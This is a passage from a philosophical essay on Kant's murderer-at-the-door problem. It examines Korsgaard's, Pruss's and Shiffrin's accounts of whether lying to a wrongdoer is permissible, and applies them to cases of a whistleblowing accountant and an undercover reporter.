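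This explains the servant's case quite well. If the servant had told the truth, the people looking for his master could have decided what to do about it. He made that decision for them, so it is reasonable for him to feel some responsibility when the decision turns out badly.

It explains the householder's case less well. His lie affects where the murderer goes, but it doesn't manipulate him into killing. The murderer has already decided to kill, and he has to decide again when he meets the friend in the street. Leaving a decision to someone respects him only if the decision is his to make, and the murderer has no right to decide whether the friend lives.

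Korsgaard says it does not follow from her explanation that one would never want to take the risk of lying to the murderer. She calls it "grotesque" for the truthful householder just to say that he has done his part. She still denies that he shares in the crime, because on her reading of Kant, people are not responsible for managing one another's conduct.

### What the householder can know

Some readers find a different argument in Kant's story about the friend who slipped out. *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, a textbook by James and Stuart Rachels, states it in general form as the argument that we can never be certain a lie will do good, so we should avoid the known evil of lying and let the consequences come as they may.

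The textbook gives two replies. The first is that we can sometimes be quite confident of what will happen, and uncertainty is then no reason to hesitate. The second is that the argument assumes we would be blameless if the truth led to a death, even though we told the murderer where to go.

The second reply can be taken further, because a householder who does not know whether his friend has left also does not know what will happen if he tells the truth. His uncertainty is a reason to compare the risks of both answers, but not a reason to prefer the truth in advance.

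Suppose the man answering the murderer thinks there is a 0.95 probability that his friend is inside, and the murderer believes whatever he hears. If he hears "yes", the murderer searches the house and kills the friend if he is there. If the friend has left, the search gives him time to escape. If the murderer hears "no", he goes away. To make the case as favourable to Kant as possible, assume that if the friend has left, the murderer always meets him after going away.

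| Answer | Friend inside (0.95) | Friend gone (0.05) | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (truthful) | Dies | Lives | 0.95 |
| "No" (a lie) | Lives | Dies | 0.05 |

The truthful answer is nineteen times as dangerous as a lie. The neighbours whom Kant imagines seizing the murderer make little difference to this. If they stop him in time with probability *n*, the risk after a truthful answer is 0.95 × (1 − *n*), which is lower than the 0.05 risk after a lie only if *n* is above about 0.947. If the murderer disbelieves half of all denials and searches anyway, the risk after a lie rises to 0.5, still well below 0.95.

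Under the original assumptions, the truth is safer only if the friend is more likely to have left than to be inside. The truth would also be safer if the murderer assumed every answer was a lie, as Michaelis expected. But then a householder who said "yes" to send the murderer away would be deceiving him with a true statement, and it is hard to see that as a point in favor of honesty.

Kant could grant all these figures, because he did not think the duty to be truthful depends on the odds. But the figures make his view of responsibility harder to accept. A householder who lowers the risk to his friend from 0.95 to 0.05, and is then unlucky, has less to answer for than one who leaves it at 0.95.

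### The lie in "The Wall"

In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells the guards a lie that, by an unlikely coincidence, leads them to his comrade Ramón Gris in the cemetery. In *El significado kantiano del final de El Muro*, Royle reads this ending as an allusion to Kant's example, one he thinks nobody had noticed before.

The two cases differ in ways that affect how much each liar should answer for. Ibbieta lied to fool his captors and laugh at them when they found out, not to save Gris. As far as he knew, silence would have protected Gris just as well. He also named a place, while Kant's householder only says that his friend is not in the house. Armed men sent to a cemetery may find somebody there, such as a gravedigger.

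Ibbieta took a small risk with other people's safety for the sake of a joke, and we can criticise him for that, whereas the householder took a small risk with his friend's life because every other answer open to him was worse. "Wrongness implicates" treats them alike, because both lied and both lies led the pursuers to the victim.

### The accountant's colleague

Suppose the accountant's records carry the signature of a young inspector. He had warned his managers about the safety failures, and they ignored him. The newspaper prints the page, readers assume he was part of the cover-up, and he never works in the industry again.

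Under Kant's doctrine, what the accountant owes him depends on whether she had a duty to leak. If leaking violated her duty, she answers for his ruin and everything else that follows. If he moves to another town to find work and a tram hits him there, she answers for that too. If leaking was her duty, she owes him nothing. If it was permissible but more than duty required, the passage in the *Lectures* suggests that she answers for the consequences, although Klampfer notes that the Kant scholar Thomas Hill treats such acts like duties.

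This is a strange way to settle the inspector's claim, because he was not a party to her confidentiality agreement and his career is ruined whether or not she was right to break it. A better question is whether she could have foreseen that readers would blame him and could have prevented it.

If she could have covered his signature without weakening the evidence, she was careless. Even by Kant's standard, a duty to leak would not excuse her, because warning the public would not have required her to reveal his name.

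If the records would have been worthless without the signature, the accountant may not deserve any blame, but she could still owe the inspector some help. Klampfer thinks that the truthful householder could have a responsibility to put the harm right without deserving blame for it. The accountant might tell the newspaper that the inspector had tried to warn his managers, or give evidence for him if he sues. Such help would be a moral remainder, something still owed after a justified act. Most of the burden should fall on the managers who concealed the failures, and some on the newspaper if it never asked the inspector for his side.

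So her liability to the inspector does not depend mainly on whether leaking breached a duty. A breach matters more to the firm, which can complain that she broke her promise. It may also matter in court, where the inspector would traditionally have to show that she was at fault.

If the accountant had kept the records secret and a customer had died because of a failure she knew about, "duty absolves" would clear her, provided that keeping her promise was her duty. But she would have foreseen the danger and could have warned people, just as the truthful householder foresaw his friend's death and could have tried to prevent it. So she cannot assume that she would bear no responsibility for the death.

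## Could everyone lie or leak for this purpose?

Later philosophers have applied Kant's universal-law formula to the householder's lie, which Kant himself did not do in 1797, and they disagree about the result. To use the formula, a person states the maxim she is acting on, including its purpose, and imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, as if by a law of nature. She then asks whether the act would still achieve its purpose there.

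### The false promise as a model

The borrower in the *Groundwork* promises to repay money he knows he cannot repay. He fails at the third step because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need made them, so he would have to will a world in which his own method fails.

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, calls this a practical contradiction. Other interpreters say the problem is that promising would cease to exist, which would make a false promise inconceivable. She objects that their reading cannot explain what is wrong with violence. If a parent intends to kill any baby that cries too much at night, in order to get some sleep, the killing would still be possible if everyone did the same. On her reading, the formula rules out acts that work only because they are exceptional, as the borrower's deceit works only because other people are honest. A maxim therefore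 has to include its purpose, since the contradiction is that the purpose would be defeated if everyone acted on the maxim.

Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, doubts that even false promising fails Kant's universal law test. He takes the maxim to be "I will promise falsely whenever it is in my interest." If everyone acted on this maxim, people would still keep many promises, because a borrower with a good job and a reputation to lose has reason to repay. If a fifth of promises were false and nobody could tell which, a lender could still be 80% confident in any one of them. Some people would believe liars even if no promise were reliable. Sesardić cites an estimate that victims lost over $12 billion in 2013 to emails promising a share of an African fortune. Even a lender who trusted nobody might lend if he expected a court to make the borrower repay.

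The first of these points depends on Sesardić's rewording. In Kant's version, everyone who is short of money makes promises without meaning to pay, so a lender who meets a needy borrower knows the promise is false. The points about gullible victims and courts apply to either version. To answer them, a Kantian has to ask whether false promises would still work as an ordinary way of getting money, rather than whether one might occasionally succeed. That question is reasonable, but answering it requires some knowledge of lenders.

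### A murderer who hides his purpose

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard applies the same test to the householder, whose maxim is roughly "I will lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is, in order to save the victim." She supposes that the murderer hides his purpose, as he would have to if he expected people to answer his questions. He knows that everyone lies to murderers, but he thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary caller, so he expects a truthful answer. The lie therefore works even if everyone in the householder's position tells it, unlike the false promise, which people would stop believing if everyone made it.

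The borrower lacks the householder's advantage, because a lender can tell that anyone who asks for a loan wants money, whereas the murderer cannot tell that the householder has recognised him.

The lie works less well the more likely the murderer thinks it is that he has been recognised. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the friend is inside or elsewhere, and that the householder knows which. Everyone who recognises a murderer says "no", and everyone else tells the truth. If the murderer thinks there is a probability *k* that the householder has recognised him, then after hearing "no" he should put the probability that the friend is inside at *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 0.05, that is about 0.05, down from 0.5, and he will probably leave. If *k* is 1, it stays at 0.5, because he knows the householder would say "no" wherever the friend was.

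For a murderer who announces himself, *k* is 1. Timmermann points out that the traditional pursuer is of this kind, since he arrives with his weapon drawn. Korsgaard concedes that her argument does not cover him. She thinks the householder could then only refuse to answer. If the murderer forces an answer, she allows a lie as self-defence, which she justifies through the humanity formula. Her universal-law argument therefore does not cover the case Kant described, in which the householder must say yes or no to a man who is openly threatening him.

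She also has to stretch the idea of deceit to cover a murderer who asks his question without giving a reason. She argues that people who ask where someone is normally have an innocent reason, such as a family emergency, and that he exploits the assumption that he has one too.

The lie to an announced murderer may not fail as clearly as Korsgaard allows. In her 1985 paper, she sees no contradiction in the maxim of relieving the poor. If everyone acted on it, there might be no poor left to relieve, but the giver wanted to end their poverty. The householder wants to keep the murderer from learning where the friend is. If everyone said "no" to announced murderers, they would learn nothing by asking, and the householder would achieve that aim without deceiving anyone. However, he also wants the murderer to go away, and a murderer who has learned nothing may decide to search the house. Whether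 the maxim defeats itself therefore depends on how we describe its purpose and on what murderers do when nobody will help them.

Korsgaard's argument relies on the murderer's deceit rather than his wickedness, so it also applies to harmless deceivers. She imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give his money to. Suppose a woman realizes what he is doing and could get some of the money by lying about herself. Even if everyone who realized this lied, he would believe her, because he thinks she suspects nothing. Korsgaard accepts that her argument cannot rule out this lie. But the woman lacks the householder's reason to lie, which is his duty to help his friend, and Korsgaard thinks she should just tell the philanthropist that she knows what he is doing.

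### Pruss's objection

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the lie fails even if the murderer hides his purpose. If it were a law that everyone lies to murderers, a murderer would know the law and know that he is a murderer. He could therefore conclude that the householder will lie to him, whatever the householder knows. Korsgaard can avoid this only if the maxim is "lie to people you believe are murderers", since the murderer can then hope that the householder does not believe he is one. Pruss thinks the real maxim is "lie to murderers".

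He argues that maxims express what people value, and that people value facts rather than their own beliefs. Someone who wants to learn from the wise wants teachers who are wise, not teachers she thinks are wise. A friend who wanted to help the householder act on his maxim would help him work out who the murderers are as well as how to lie to them.

Pruss also imagines a drug that cures one unpleasant disease but kills people who have another, which even well-trained doctors easily mistake for the first. A doctor who knows her patient has the curable disease may prescribe the drug. But if every doctor prescribed it whenever she thought she knew, many patients would die, defeating the doctors' purpose of making people happier. Pruss concludes that we get the wrong answer if we test the maxim in terms of what doctors believe.

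These examples leave open what kind of world we should imagine. A person can act on "lie to murderers" only by lying to people she believes are murderers, so even if everyone acted on it, a murderer whom nobody suspects would still get honest answers. Pruss acknowledges this but replies that Kant asks us to imagine a law of nature, which would make people lie to murderers even without recognising them. But the householder does not intend to lie to strangers without knowing why, so if his lie would fail in such a world, that hardly shows that he is making an exception of himself.

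Kant's wording also counts against Pruss, because the borrower's maxim begins "If I believe myself to be in pecuniary distress". A doctor who knows that she and her colleagues often confuse the two diseases has good reason to hesitate over the drug, so the version about belief seems sensible in that case.

Pruss raises a simpler objection in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, which is that Korsgaard's account forbids lying to murderers who are open about their intentions. People who think one may lie to save a life rarely make this depend on whether the murderer hid his intentions.

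### Tailored maxims

Korsgaard and Pruss assume that the householder's maxim mentions murderers. If his maxim were "I will lie when it is convenient", it would fail for the same reason the borrower's does.

*The Elements of Moral Philosophy* argues that Kant reached an absolute ban on lying by choosing too broad a rule. On this reading, anyone who lies follows the rule "It is okay to lie". If everyone adopted this rule, people would stop believing one another and lying would become impossible, so nobody may lie. The textbook credits Anscombe with finding the mistake. The householder's rule might instead be "I will lie when doing so would save someone's life", which the textbook says everyone could adopt. It draws this conclusion too quickly, because murderers who announced themselves would learn not to believe the answers. But the textbook is right that an absolute ban does not follow from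 Kant's formula unless every lie has the same maxim.

In "Modern Moral Philosophy", Anscombe thought Kant's rule was useless until someone specified which descriptions of an act are relevant. If the householder may add details until his maxim passes, others can do the same. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) discusses an example of Derek Parfit's, in which a man steals a wallet from a woman who happens to be wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. If his maxim is to steal in exactly those circumstances, he can will everyone to act on it, because hardly anyone will ever have the chance.

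The usual reply is that nobody can choose a maxim at will. Pruss imagines someone who murders a noisy neighbour and claims to be acting on a maxim about pianists who trained as accountants and are 181.223904 cm tall. The neighbour's height has nothing to do with why he was killed, so it does not belong in the maxim. One way to find out what does belong is to ask which differences in the situation would have changed what the person did. The thief would presumably still have taken the wallet if the woman had been eating cherries. The householder would have told the truth if the caller had been a postman, so the danger to his friend is part of his maxim.

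This exposes people who invent a maxim to pass the test, but it does not fully answer Parfit, who stipulates that the thief really acts on the strange maxim. Barbara Herman, a defender of Kant, holds that people must learn which features of a situation matter morally before they can form a maxim fit to test. On her view, the thief's description is defective even if he is sincere. That is plausible, but it means the formula alone cannot settle the householder's case. Kant and Constant disagreed about whether the murderer's purpose makes a lie to him relevantly different from other lies. Anyone who includes that purpose in the maxim because it matters morally already partly agrees with Constant.

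The textbook keeps a weaker requirement, that people break a rule only for reasons they would be willing for everyone to act on. Most people would be willing for others to lie to murderers, but a swindler who enjoyed the contest might also be willing for everyone to swindle. Korsgaard insists that what a person can will is not a matter of taste, so she looks for a contradiction instead.

A plainly wrong act can pass the universal law test even when its maxim is sincere and natural. Korsgaard admits she has trouble finding a contradiction in killing for revenge, because the killer gets his revenge however many others do the same. She also says Kant's theory is "least helpful and least plausible" where others have already introduced evil into the situation, and gives his debate with Constant as an example.

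### The accountant's maxim

The accountant's maxim is to copy confidential records when her employer conceals a danger, in order to warn the people exposed to it. She can do this only because the firm trusted her with the records. In this respect she resembles a man in another of Kant's examples, who keeps money that somebody left with him for safekeeping. If everyone kept such deposits, nobody would make them. Hegel objected that a world without deposits is not contradictory. Korsgaard replies that the man needs deposits to exist, because he is using one to get the money. The accountant likewise needs employers to confide in their accountants.

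It is less clear that they would stop. Her maxim does not apply to most secrets, so an employer whose only secrets are salaries and client lists has little to fear from it. An employer who is hiding a danger might carry on as before, and leaks would still work. Or he might expect to be exposed and remove the danger, so that nobody needed a warning. The accountant would then have got what she wanted, just as the giver does when poverty ends. But he might instead hide the danger better, by telling fewer people and putting nothing in writing. If most employers did that, her maxim would defeat itself, and their customers might be less safe than before.

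Which of these is most likely depends on how much it costs to remove a danger and how many people have to know about the danger. A firm cannot easily hide its accounts from its accountants, but two engineers who take a dangerous shortcut can keep it to themselves.

If everyone leaked only when an employer really was concealing a danger, honest employers would be safe. In practice people would leak when they believed their employer was doing so, and some would be wrong, like the doctors who confuse the two diseases. Honest employers would then have reason to guard their records against their own staff. So Pruss's way of stating maxims makes the accountant's leak easier to defend, though it makes the householder's lie harder to defend. The accountant could also add to her maxim that she will first ask someone competent whether the records prove what they seem to. This is not a trick like the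 thief's strawberries, provided she really would not leak if the answer were no.

Spite does not necessarily change the result. Suppose the accountant publishes evidence of concealed dangers to embarrass her manager. If everyone did this, such evidence would still embarrass managers. But if she would have published anything embarrassing, whether or not it revealed a danger, her maxim is much broader, and no employer could confide in staff who all acted on it.

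If the accountant keeps quiet, she also acts on a maxim, perhaps "I will keep my employer's dangerous secrets, in order to keep my job." A world of such employees could exist. But she could not consistently will it, just as the comfortable man could not will a world without help, because she uses lifts and medicines herself and depends on other people to warn her when they are dangerous. This gives her an imperfect duty to help people avoid such dangers, which she might fulfil by going to a regulator rather than a newspaper. For Korsgaard, imperfect duties always come second to perfect ones, so if copying the records violated a perfect duty, the duty to help would not give the accountant a reason to copy them.

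### The reporter's maxim

The reporter's maxim might be "I will take a job under a false name when I suspect a company of breaking the law, in order to film the violations." Korsgaard's example of cheating in an entrance examination is the closest model. If everyone cheated, many incompetent people would get in, and the college would select its students in some other way. Cheating could never be the standard way of getting in, because it depends on some other method of selection. Similarly, if most applicants gave false names, employers would stop relying on application forms and check identities another way.

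But most applicants would not give false names even if everyone acted on the reporter's maxim, because most people who apply for a job want the job and suspect nothing. The managers of a company that breaks the law are also in much the same position as the murderer who hides his purpose. They know what the company is doing, and they may assume the applicant does not.

The murderer, though, has to judge one man's answer on the spot. Employers can take weeks, and can check every applicant without knowing which one to suspect. They would probably not bother if a reporter turned up once in ten years, but if one turned up every month, they would ask for passports, telephone previous employers and search people for cameras, and the reporter's method would stop working.

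How often this would happen depends partly on who acts on the maxim. Professional journalists are few, so if only they act on it, employers may do nothing. If everyone who suspects a company does, campaigners, competitors and angry customers will apply for jobs too, and the checks will be worth their cost. A maxim that passes only because few people are in a position to act on it is uncomfortably similar to the wallet thief's. The reporter can reply that his profession is relevant in a way that strawberries are not, because he knows how to verify what he films and has an editor who can refuse to publish it. This reply is good if he would give up the plan without those safeguards.

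Korsgaard's argument about deceivers also has an awkward consequence for the reporter. Suppose a manager sees through him and tells him a false story to protect the company. The reporter would believe it even if every such manager lied, because he thinks nobody has recognised him. By this test the manager's lie is as acceptable as the householder's, although the manager is concealing a crime and the householder is preventing one. Korsgaard could say that the manager has no good reason to lie, as she says of the woman who deceives the philanthropist, but she would then be judging him by his reasons rather than by whether everyone could do the same.

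## Deceiving a wrongdoer under the humanity formula

The universal-law formula allows at least some lies to murderers, but the humanity formula, which forbids using any person merely as a means, seems to allow none. Kant explains why when he returns to the example of a man who borrows money on a false promise. The lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower is treating him or share the purpose of the borrower's act. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard turns these remarks into a test, but argues that the householder may lie to the murderer even though the lie fails it.

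### What a deceived person cannot agree to

The test depends on the difference between "cannot agree" and "would not agree". People often would not agree to things that others may rightly do to them. A shopkeeper, for instance, would rather her rival did not cut his prices. People may also not mind something that wrongs them. Korsgaard imagines a thief who steals an object that its owner was about to give him. The owner may not even be annoyed, but the thief has still used her merely as a means. If the test depended on what people minded, whether a theft was wrong would depend on how the victim felt about it.

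To show why agreement is impossible, she supposes that someone asks you for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. You know he is lying but want him to have the money anyway. If you tell him to forget the promise and take the money, you are giving him a present. If you keep quiet and hand it over, you are only pretending to accept his promise. Either way, you have not accepted a false promise in the ordinary sense, because nobody can do that while knowing it is false.

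The test is to imagine that the other person sees through your plan and could prevent it. If that would make what you planned to do to her impossible, she cannot agree to it. Any act that works only through someone's ignorance or powerlessness fails this test. Deception relies on ignorance and coercion on powerlessness, and Korsgaard calls deception and coercion the most fundamental ways of wronging other people.

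The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose for a similar reason. He thinks he is helping the borrower have some money for a week, but the borrower means to keep it. He might have been happy to give him the money, but he never had the chance to decide.

Someone might object that people can agree in advance to be deceived. For example, a patient could tell her doctor not to reveal a fatal illness, even if she asks. Korsgaard replies that this patient has only agreed to remain uninformed, because if she later asks whether she is dying, she will know that she cannot rely on the answer. Poker is harder to explain this way, since players agree to bluffing and are still fooled by it. But unlike the murderer, they have at least chosen to play a game in which people bluff.

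"He isn't here" protects the friend only if the murderer does not know that it is a lie, so the murderer cannot agree to being deceived. His wickedness makes no difference, because an innocent caller could not agree to it either. Kant rejected complete contempt even for wrongdoers, because it implies that they could never improve.

The same reasoning condemns much more than lying. In *Lying, Deception and Kant*, Pruss imagines a woman fleeing from a murderer who drops her handkerchief on the left-hand road and then carefully takes the right-hand one. Even people who think lying is always wrong would allow this trick, since she tells no lie, but it depends on the murderer's ignorance just as a lie would. Pruss considers this a more serious problem for Kantians than the householder's lie. He thinks the special wrong in lying is that the liar invites someone's trust and betrays it at the same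 moment, which he compares to treason. A murderer who follows footprints relies only on the general fact that they show where people have walked, without trusting anyone.

Pruss's view explains why the woman may lay a false trail, but it still implies that the householder's lie is wrong. That implication is less convincing if the murderer has forced him to answer, because it is odd to say that a man invites trust when he is made to speak at sword point.

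Perhaps the householder does not use the murderer at all. The borrower needs a lender, but the householder would rather the murderer had never come. *Never Merely as a Means* suggests a more general way to resist the test. It holds that your consent matters to whether I use you merely as a means only if I have a duty not to act without it. I need my neighbour's consent to borrow her ladder because I owe it to her to leave her things alone unless she agrees. If the householder owes the murderer no such duty when the murderer asks about the friend, the murderer's inability to agree to being deceived does not show that the householder wrongs him. But then the humanity formula cannot settle the case until we know what we owe a murderer, which is what Constant and Kant disagreed about.

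### An ideal for ordinary life and a limit that always holds

Korsgaard instead accepts that the humanity formula condemns every lie, and concludes that we should not follow it in all circumstances. She thinks Kant's two formulas differ on whether one may lie to a murderer who hides his purpose, although Kant thought they were equivalent. She argues that they express the same idea, but that the humanity formula is stricter. It forbids everything the universal-law formula forbids, because someone who acts on a maxim that others in his position could not act on treats his own reasons as weightier than theirs, and so fails to respect their humanity. It also forbids some things that the universal-law formula allows.

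She models her theory on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls first asks what a perfectly just society would be like if everyone obeyed its rules and conditions were favourable. In such a society everyone has equal liberties, and nobody may trade them for wealth. But in a very poor country, equal liberties may make no real difference to the worst off. Rawls allows some temporary inequality there if it helps create the conditions in which equal liberty would mean something. Equal liberty then becomes a goal to work towards. However bad conditions are, Rawls still requires inequalities to benefit everyone, especially those who have least.

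Korsgaard proposes the same structure for personal morality. In ordinary life, the humanity formula is an ideal to live up to. If you want someone's help, you give her the facts and let her decide, and if you think she is making a mistake, you argue with her. When living up to this ideal would make you a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work toward, and special principles for dealing with evil apply. Kant already had such principles for states. He allowed a nation under attack to fight, but drew up laws of war meant to keep peace as the aim even during the fighting.

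The ideal still helps people choose between bad options. Korsgaard thinks it would be better to kick the murderer off the porch than to lie to him, if this would not seriously hurt him, because a lie interferes more directly with his power to reason. She cites Cardinal Newman, who thought one should knock the man down and call the police. The ideal also gives justice priority over the pursuit of good ends, and respect priority over benevolence. The universal-law formula still applies however bad the circumstances are, so nobody is ever justified in doing what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

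Under a simpler theory, people should be honest unless the consequences would be very bad. Korsgaard objects that this leaves unclear how bad is bad enough, and that if very bad consequences justify a lie, it is hard to say why slightly bad ones do not. Her own theory allows a lie in response to evil, but not merely to avoid bad consequences. It also explains why the householder might regret a lie he was right to tell, because he still identifies with the ideal he had to depart from. The philosopher Bernard Williams complained that utilitarians have to regard such regret as irrational. The householder has more reason for regret than someone who misses a lunch appointment because she has broken her leg, since everyone who makes appointments understands that they lapse in such cases.

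### Two reasons to lie to the murderer

Most people think the householder ought to lie, not only that he may. Korsgaard gives two reasons for this, the first of which is the duty of mutual aid. This duty is imperfect, so it could not justify a lie that a perfect duty forbade. But once the lie is permissible, the duty counts in favour of telling it, and in an emergency may even require it.

Her second reason is self-respect. The murderer is treating the householder's honesty as a predictable habit he can exploit. She thinks the householder owes it to the humanity in himself not to let anyone use his honesty for evil, and that this is probably a perfect duty. Kant did not make this claim, but he told his readers not to let others trample on their rights with impunity.

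This second reason reverses one of Kant's arguments. Kant thought a liar degrades himself by saying what he does not think. Korsgaard thinks the householder would degrade himself by telling the truth, because he would be letting a murderer use him. Both could be right, in which case the duty to oneself gives the householder a reason to lie and a reason not to, and he needs something like her two-level theory to explain why the reason to lie takes precedence.

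### Methods and purposes

For Korsgaard, the lie is permissible because the murderer is using deception or force, which people may resist, and not because of his evil purpose or either of the reasons above. She finds the same thought in Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*, where he says that if silence cannot save me, "my lie is a weapon of defense". She also allows people to resist force with lies when they cannot resist it with force, which covers the murderer who announces his purpose and extorts an answer.

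Suppose instead that a man asks where your friend is staying because he wants to invite him to a card game. The man knows your friend is a recovering gambler and finds this funny. His purpose is cruel, but he hides nothing and threatens nobody. On Korsgaard's view, you may refuse to answer, and you may tell him what you think of him, but you may not lie. This rules out deceiving people just because you disapprove of their aims. It also limits those who want to expose wrongdoing. A campaigner who thinks an arms company's lawful and open business is wicked may not lie to the company for that reason.

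Korsgaard's disguised philanthropist raises the opposite problem, because his purpose is good but his method is bad. He pretends to conduct a survey, which puts him in what Korsgaard calls a "morally unprotected position", so Korsgaard cannot rule out lying to him when a woman sees through the pretence and wants his money. She can say only that the woman has neither of the householder's reasons for lying to the murderer. Kant recognises no duty to promote one's own happiness, and nobody lies for money out of self-respect. Korsgaard also blames the philanthropist, especially if he chose the trick because he expected people to lie to him, since we are not supposed to assume that others will behave badly.

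This is not enough to condemn the woman. She may be taking money that would otherwise go to someone in real need, and it seems too mild to say she merely lacked a good reason for her lie. Korsgaard could avoid this result by taking the comparison with self-defence more strictly. A weapon of defence is for protecting someone, and the survey threatens nobody. But to know whether a deception threatens anyone, we usually have to know what the deceiver wants to achieve. Whether others may lie to him then depends partly on his purpose, so Korsgaard can no longer separate his purpose from his method as neatly as she wanted.

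As the theory stands, a good purpose neither permits a person to deceive first nor protects him from deception in return. The reporter who applies for a job under a false name might reply that the company deceived its customers first. Korsgaard does allow lies that counteract a deceiver's aims. But the householder is answering a man who has come to him, and extending this permission to someone who seeks out a deceiver to lie to would require further argument.

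### Which formula should give way?

In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Kahn doubts that Korsgaard's position is consistent. In her work as a whole, she holds that both formulas are built into the nature of action, so anyone who acts is subject to them. If so, it is unclear why the universal-law formula should take priority when the two conflict. People subject to two rules normally obey the stricter one. A driver who faces a national speed limit of 70 and a local limit of 30 can obey both by driving at 30. The householder could likewise comply with both formulas by not lying.

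Korsgaard might answer that the universal-law formula is more basic, because the humanity formula forbids everything the universal-law formula forbids, and more. Kahn thinks this could solve the problem, but asks what Korsgaard's argument for the universal-law formula establishes. Korsgaard argues that anyone who chooses freely must act on a law of her own, and that the formula requires only that she choose one. In her later book *The Sources of Normativity*, she admits that even an egoist or a person who acts on whatever desire she has at the moment does this. But if everyone already follows the formula, it cannot set the limit that nobody may cross. Kahn concludes that Korsgaard must have understood the formula differently when she derived actual duties from it.

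The objection is stronger against Korsgaard's philosophy as a whole than against the two-level theory. Someone could accept that theory without believing that either formula is built into action, and could say that the humanity formula binds us fully only when other people comply with it. But that person would need another reason for setting the formula aside when others do not comply. If the only reason is that obeying it would be disastrous, that person has returned to the measure of "very bad consequences" that Korsgaard wanted to replace.

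A murderer who announces himself as one is also a problem, because Korsgaard permits lying to him only as self-defence. If the universal-law formula is a limit that always holds, self-defence cannot override it, so she has to show that the formula permits this lie. The formula may also permit too much, as her difficulty in ruling out killing for revenge suggests. People dealing with evil would therefore need a good deal of guidance from the ideal, but so far she has given them only a few priorities.

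### Three other repairs

In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), Schapiro also distinguishes ideal from nonideal circumstances, but she thinks bad circumstances can change the act itself. She argues that Kantians can hold that actions are right or wrong in themselves and still accept that such actions can become corrupted. A handshake is normally a greeting, but not if the other person is using it to pull you off balance. In the same way, a true answer normally treats the person who asks as a partner in deciding what to do, but a true answer to the murderer would keep only the outward form of honesty. In *Kantian Rigorism Revised* (2018), Saarloos defends Schapiro's view as a response to this case.

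This explains why the householder need not be proud of telling the truth. However, it requires a way to tell when circumstances have corrupted an act, and a person who wants to lie will quickly conclude that they have. An employee whose manager once misled her about a bonus might decide that honesty between them no longer means anything. Also, even if a true answer has lost its value, a false one may still be impermissible. The householder could avoid giving either answer if it were safe to stay silent.

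In *The murderer at the door*, Cholbi (2009) treats the lie as a defence of the innocent. Kant thought we have a perfect duty to ourselves to preserve our own lives. Cholbi argues that this duty can require us to lie to an unjust attacker and that, because our duties to ourselves and to others are symmetrical, we may also have to lie to protect someone else. His argument has the advantage of applying whether or not the murderer hides his purpose.

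The weak point of Cholbi's argument is the symmetry it assumes between oneself and others. Kant told us to pursue our own perfection and other people's happiness, and he did not think we could instead pursue our own happiness and other people's perfection. Nor did he think self-preservation justifies every lie. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he describes a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man, and Kant thinks he ought to refuse. The example does not refute Cholbi, because that lie would destroy an innocent person, whereas the householder's would save one. But Cholbi still has to explain which lies self-preservation permits.

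Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, rejects the obvious explanation that we may lie to a murderer because we may use force against him and a lie is milder. A bank teller with a gun to her head knows what the robber is doing and may find a chance to resist. A man who gives money to a swindler for a new church roof doesn't know there is anything to resist, so he willingly helps the swindler cheat him. Mahon concludes that deception uses a person more completely than coercion does, and that a permission to use force never implies a permission to deceive.

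But Mahon's comparison assumes that the force and the deception do equal harm. Enough force to stop a murderer may cripple him or get the householder killed, while the lie only wastes the murderer's time. Mahon is right that the permission to lie does not follow automatically. Cholbi needs to argue for it separately, and the difference in harm would be a good starting point.

Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, defends a repair that does not treat lying as a weapon. On her view, people need to be able to rely on one another's word to cooperate and settle conflicts without violence. This applies to enemies too, who may have no other peaceful way out. A liar acts on a reason that, if everyone accepted it, would make it irrational to rely on what anybody says. Shiffrin treats deception as a separate matter and thinks a lie is wrong even if it deceives nobody.

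In some situations, however, there is good reason to suspend the presumption that a speaker is being truthful. When a host tells a late guest that he has caused no trouble, her main purpose is to make him feel welcome. Shiffrin calls such situations "justified suspended contexts" and thinks the murderer's question creates one. Her reason is that anyone who willingly told him where the friend was would be complicit in the murder, not that the murderer has forfeited a right to the truth. Since nobody could ethically give him that information, the presumption of truthfulness cannot apply to what the householder says about it.

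Shiffrin's permission to answer the murderer falsely is narrow. According to Simpson's *Speech Matters*, a review of Shiffrin's book of the same name, the householder may give a false answer about where his friend is, but may not volunteer an elaborate story or pretend to be helping the murderer. Mahon notes that Shiffrin also thinks it wrong to promise the murderer that one is telling the truth and then lie. She even condemns a negotiator who secures the release of hostages by falsely telling their captor that his demands have been met.

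Shiffrin therefore disagrees with Korsgaard about lying to liars. She thinks that lying to someone because he lied first treats his wrongdoing as a reason to cut off moral relations with him. Wrongdoers usually need other people's help to reform, and they cannot accept it if they have no reason to believe what anyone tells them. So we must be especially truthful with them about how they can make amends.

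Two of her critics, Kate Greasley and Christopher Mills, question how sharp the boundaries of a suspended context are. Shiffrin replies that a limit can be real even if we know only roughly where it lies. But a householder could reach that limit quickly. "He isn't here" helps the friend only if the murderer still presumes that the householder is truthful. If the murderer then asks whose coat is hanging in the hall, the householder has to say it is his own, and if the coat is obviously too small, he has to invent a nephew who left it there. A permission that covers the first answer but not the third would do little to protect the friend.

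Simpson accepts that such lies go against our ideals of community, but asks why they should count as more than pro tanto wrongs, which an emergency can outweigh. Shiffrin fears that lying to wrongdoers destroys the basis for reconciling with them. Simpson replies that if we can rebuild relations with people who have committed violence, we can surely rebuild them after a deception. That seems right, although accepting it means giving up the hope of settling such cases without weighing competing reasons. The negotiator could lie to free the hostages, and someone could later explain to their captor why she did it.

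## Breaking a promise of secrecy to reveal wrongdoing

Everything the accountant tells the newspaper is true, so the arguments about lying to a murderer do not apply to her directly. If she wrongs the firm, she does so by breaking her promise to keep its records confidential, and perhaps by breaking a law.

### Does the promise bind her?

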